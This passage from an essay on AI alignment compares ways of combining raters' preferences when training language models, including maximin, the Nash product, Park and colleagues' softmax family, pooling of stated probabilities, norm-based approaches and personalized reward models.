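The developer could instead choose the answer whose worst-off rater is best off. That answer is C, which leaves nobody below 4. This rule doesn't depend on the sizes of people's gains, so C would still win if we squared every number in the first table. But like leximin, it needs comparable levels of utility, because we have to know that Mei is worse off with A than Karim is with B.

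Levels are harder to estimate than units, because raters' offsets no longer cancel. If Karim's scores are always 30 points below everyone else's, he will look like the worst-off rater whatever the model does, and the developer will train the model to please him alone. Pairwise choices are no better, since they contain no information about any rater's zero point.

A weaker form of protection avoids part of this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against what that person would get if the model chose at random between two answers. They then maximize a weighted sum while limiting how much anyone can lose. If the limit is that nobody may do worse on average than with random choices, the developer can check it by comparing each person's outcome with that person's own result under random choice. A limit of 2 units would require a common unit, and the weighted sum requires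 one under either limit.

### The Nash product

The Nash product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies people's gains over a baseline. In a negotiation, the baseline is what each person would get if the talks failed. Dividing Mei's gains by 10 divides all three products by 10, so C still wins. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the product partly because developers don't have to tune the relative scales of different rewards.

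The product still compares people's gains, but as proportions. Doubling Ruth's gain counts as much as doubling Mei's, however large or small either gain was. Caradonna and Raines therefore classify the rule as a sum of utilities, with the logarithm of each person's gain as the utility. In the earlier nut allergy example, if everyone's worst option is the baseline, the product selects the brief warning. That is better for Ruth than no warning, which relative utilitarianism selected, but she still doesn't get the full warning because it would slightly annoy two people.

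The bigger difficulty is the baseline. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward function for each person or group from pairwise choices, then look for the model with the highest product of rewards. Because pairwise choices don't determine a zero point, they add the same constant to everyone's rewards, large enough to make them all positive. They acknowledge that this constant cancels out of every comparison in the data but can change which model is best. For example, adding 10 to every number in the first table makes B win instead of C.

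This constant also makes the ranking depend on units again. If we add a large constant *K* to three people's utilities, the product is roughly *K*³ + *K*² × (the sum of the utilities), so it ranks answers almost exactly as the sum does. If we divide Mei's original numbers by 10 and then add 10 to everyone's, the products for A, B and C are about 2,424, 2,002 and 2,247, so A wins. The Nash product's ranking is independent of units only if each person's baseline is measured in that person's own unit.

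*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that designers must specify what each participant would get without cooperation, but usually leave it implicit. For a chatbot's answer, there are at least three candidates:

- **No answer.** This is easy to understand, but some answers are worse than none. If two people lose 2 units each and a third gains 5, the product is 20, because the two negative numbers cancel. The developer would have to exclude every answer that leaves anyone below the baseline, and on a divisive question there might be none left.
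- **What the person could get elsewhere.** Suppose Mei can get advice worth 6 from a friend. Her gain is then 4 from B and 1 from C, and B wins by 48 to 20. Having a good alternative has moved the result in her favour. That makes sense in a negotiation, because she could walk away, but it seems backwards for a public service, where people with nowhere else to go often have the strongest claim.
- **The person's worst available answer.** This requires no outside information, and with the three answers in the table C wins. But if we add a fourth answer worth −10 to everyone, B wins, although nobody would ever choose the new answer.

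None of these baselines is obviously right. A developer could at least find the first one by asking raters, for each answer, whether they would prefer it to no answer.

### From the minimum to the maximum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules that includes both the average and the minimum. They first learn a reward function for each person, then combine the rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ for an answer with the formula

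(1/α) × log[(e^(α*r*₁) + … + e^(α*r*ₙ))/*n*]

When α is 0, they use the plain average instead, which is the limit of this formula. A negative α gives more weight to people with low rewards, and a positive α gives more weight to people with high ones. If we treat the utilities in the first table as rewards, the results are:

| | α → −∞ (minimum) | α = −1 | α = 0 (average) | α = 1 | α → ∞ (maximum) |
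|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 2.1 | 4 | 5.2 | 6 |
| Answer B | 3 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Answer C | 4 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7 |

C wins with the first two settings and B wins with the others. A developer can therefore choose how much priority to give to the worst off, and can state that choice as a single number.

But these rules need more information about people than the sum does. Park and colleagues justify the family with six conditions, one of which is that adding constants to people's rewards must not change the ranking. As they write it, the constant can differ from person to person, and only the average meets the condition. For example, when α is −1, adding 20 to Mei's rewards makes A win instead of C. The other rules meet the condition only if everyone's constant is the same, which assumes that everyone's rewards have the same zero point. Another condition favours more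 equal rewards, and the rules with a positive α violate it.

For any finite α other than 0, even a common zero and a common unit are not enough. Dividing all nine numbers by 100 leaves everyone's relative position the same, but with α at −1 it changes the winner from C to B. The developer has to know what one unit of reward amounts to before the value of α has any meaning.

It also matters whether people's rewards are combined before or after averaging over answers. Suppose Ruth gets 10 from formal answers and 0 from informal ones, Karim has the opposite tastes, and both get 4 from neutral answers. A model that writes formally for half of all prompts and informally for the rest gives each of them 5 on average. Park and colleagues combine people's rewards for each answer before averaging, so if they combined them by taking the minimum, they would select the neutral model, which both people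 like less. Zhong and colleagues average each person's rewards first, so they would select the mixed model. Choosing the neutral model is the kind of Pareto violation that Harsanyi's theorem predicts for rules other than a weighted sum.

### Pooling stated probabilities

Park and colleagues also describe a method that uses percentages instead of rewards. Each rater divides 100% among the answers according to how much they like them, and the developer pools the percentages. For each answer, the developer takes the average of the raters' percentages when α is 1 and their geometric mean when α is 0. As α falls towards −∞, the result approaches the lowest percentage any rater gave that answer. The developer then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

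If raters' percentages follow the multi-answer version of the Bradley–Terry model, Ruth and Karim would both give about 67% to A, 9% to B and 24% to C. Mei would give 95% to B, 5% to C and almost nothing to A. The average puts A first with 44%, while the geometric mean puts B first with 52%. Averaging limits Mei's influence because she has only 100% to distribute, however much is at stake for her. It gives every rater the same total influence without measuring whether they care equally.

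Park and colleagues state a theorem that pooling percentages is equivalent to combining rewards with the same α, provided that everyone's rewards have a common lower bound. The proof needs a stronger assumption, because turning percentages back into rewards requires adding a constant for each person, equal to the logarithm of the sum of e^*r* over all the answers. These constants can differ even when the bounds are the same, as they do for rewards of 2, 0 and 0 and rewards of 2, 2 and 0. The constants cancel only when α is 0. The geometric mean then ranks answers by average reward without needing a common zero, though it still needs a common unit.

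Pooling can also reward dishonesty. In Park and colleagues' example, one rater prefers the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, and all the others prefer the second by 80% to 20%. Pooling by the lowest percentage each answer receives gives the second answer 67%. If the lone rater instead claims to prefer the first by 87% to 13%, the first answer wins by 60% to 40%, no matter how many people disagree. Park and colleagues would prevent this by charging raters for the effect of their reports on everyone else. They prove that each rater then does best by being honest and that the result maximizes total welfare. But they define a person's welfare by the distance between their true percentages and the pooled ones, and they add up these distances as if the same distance mattered equally to everyone.

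The combining rules have had little testing on real disagreements. Park and colleagues applied them to three qualities of a summary (accuracy, coverage and coherence) rather than to three groups of people, and presented sample outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that this work and similar proposals make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of the links to social choice theory are not yet "settled practice". Wojtowicz and colleagues place Park and colleagues' work among several methods that each pursue a particular aim, and offer a single framework for comparing such aims. Their framework begins with a weighted sum, which they justify by Harsanyi's theorem, so the developer still has to choose the weights.

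### Agreeing on norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that developers should try to satisfy combined preferences at all. They argue that a person may be unable to rank some options because they involve values the person can't trade off against each other. Comparing such options between people is harder still. They accept that some comparisons are easy, such as weighing one person's severe illness against another's inconvenience of wearing a mask, but argue that each comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

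Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the preferences developers collect are often the wrong ones to add up. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total may measure users' enjoyment accurately, but it leaves out the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. The researchers think that maximizing the satisfaction of everyone's preferences with a single powerful AI would be impossibly hard to compute, and that no developer would have an incentive to build such a system.

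Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system should agree on norms for its role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Ratings would then be evidence about how well an answer meets the norms. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing all their preferences. Where people can't agree, they suggest asking what people would agree to, or letting each group run its own system if this does little harm to outsiders.

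A utilitarian can reply that norms also trade some people's interests against others'. A norm that leads the model to give answer A benefits Ruth and Karim at Mei's expense. Suppose we count Ruth and Karim equally. A weighted sum selects A only if one unit of Mei's utility counts for at most a third of one of theirs, B only if it counts for at least two thirds, and C only if it counts for something in between. If people choose a norm without discussing these weights, their choice still favours some weights over others. Halpern and colleagues make a related point about constitutions, the written principles that some developers use to train models. Somebody has to combine different people's views about which principles to include, and decide what to do when the principles conflict.

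This reply shows that norms don't avoid the problem of comparing people's interests. To decide whether Mei could reasonably reject answer A, people would have to consider whether her loss of 9 is more serious than the others' gains of 2. But the reply doesn't show that norms must follow fixed weights. If copyright holders have a veto, no number of happy readers can outweigh it, so no finite weight describes that policy. The reply also gives developers no method for finding the right weights, so it doesn't support adding raw scores. In practice, whoever negotiates the norms should examine who gains and who loses from them.

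### Personal models

When an answer affects only the person who asked for it, the developer may not need to combine preferences. In the first table, the developer could give A to Ruth and Karim and B to Mei. Everyone would then get their favourite, so this arrangement is best whatever units we use. In the table's units, it totals 21, which is 4 more than the best single answer.

One person rarely provides enough ratings to train a reward model. Park and colleagues therefore use everyone's ratings to learn a shared description of the answers, then learn how much each part of that description matters to each person. They tested the method on five people who had each compared thousands of summaries. With the larger of their two language models, it predicted choices better than a single pooled reward model. They also tried sorting people into two clusters with one reward model each, which needs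 less data per person. But the developer then has to combine preferences within each cluster, so the problem of units remains among the people in that cluster.

Another approach is to offer several answers and let the user pick. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) prove that a model can be trained to write *k* answers so that, with a probability of at least *k*/(*k* + 1), a randomly chosen user will like at least one of them as much as any rival model's single answer. The probability is at least two thirds for two answers and three quarters for three, and no method can guarantee more. Existing training methods may fall well short of this, because they can produce a model that writes the majority's favourite every time, which makes the extra answers useless. Cai and Zheng's method uses only rankings, so it shares the weakness of voting that the users it fails to satisfy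 might be the ones with the most to lose.

Personal models don't settle questions that affect other people. If Karim wants help writing an insulting message to Ruth, a model that follows his preferences also affects her. Other people are also affected if a model reproduces copyrighted stories or explains how to make a weapon. The developer still has to decide how to treat new users whose preferences are unknown, and whether to spend a limited budget on better cooking answers or better programming answers. All these decisions affect more than one person, so someone still has to weigh one person's interests against another's.
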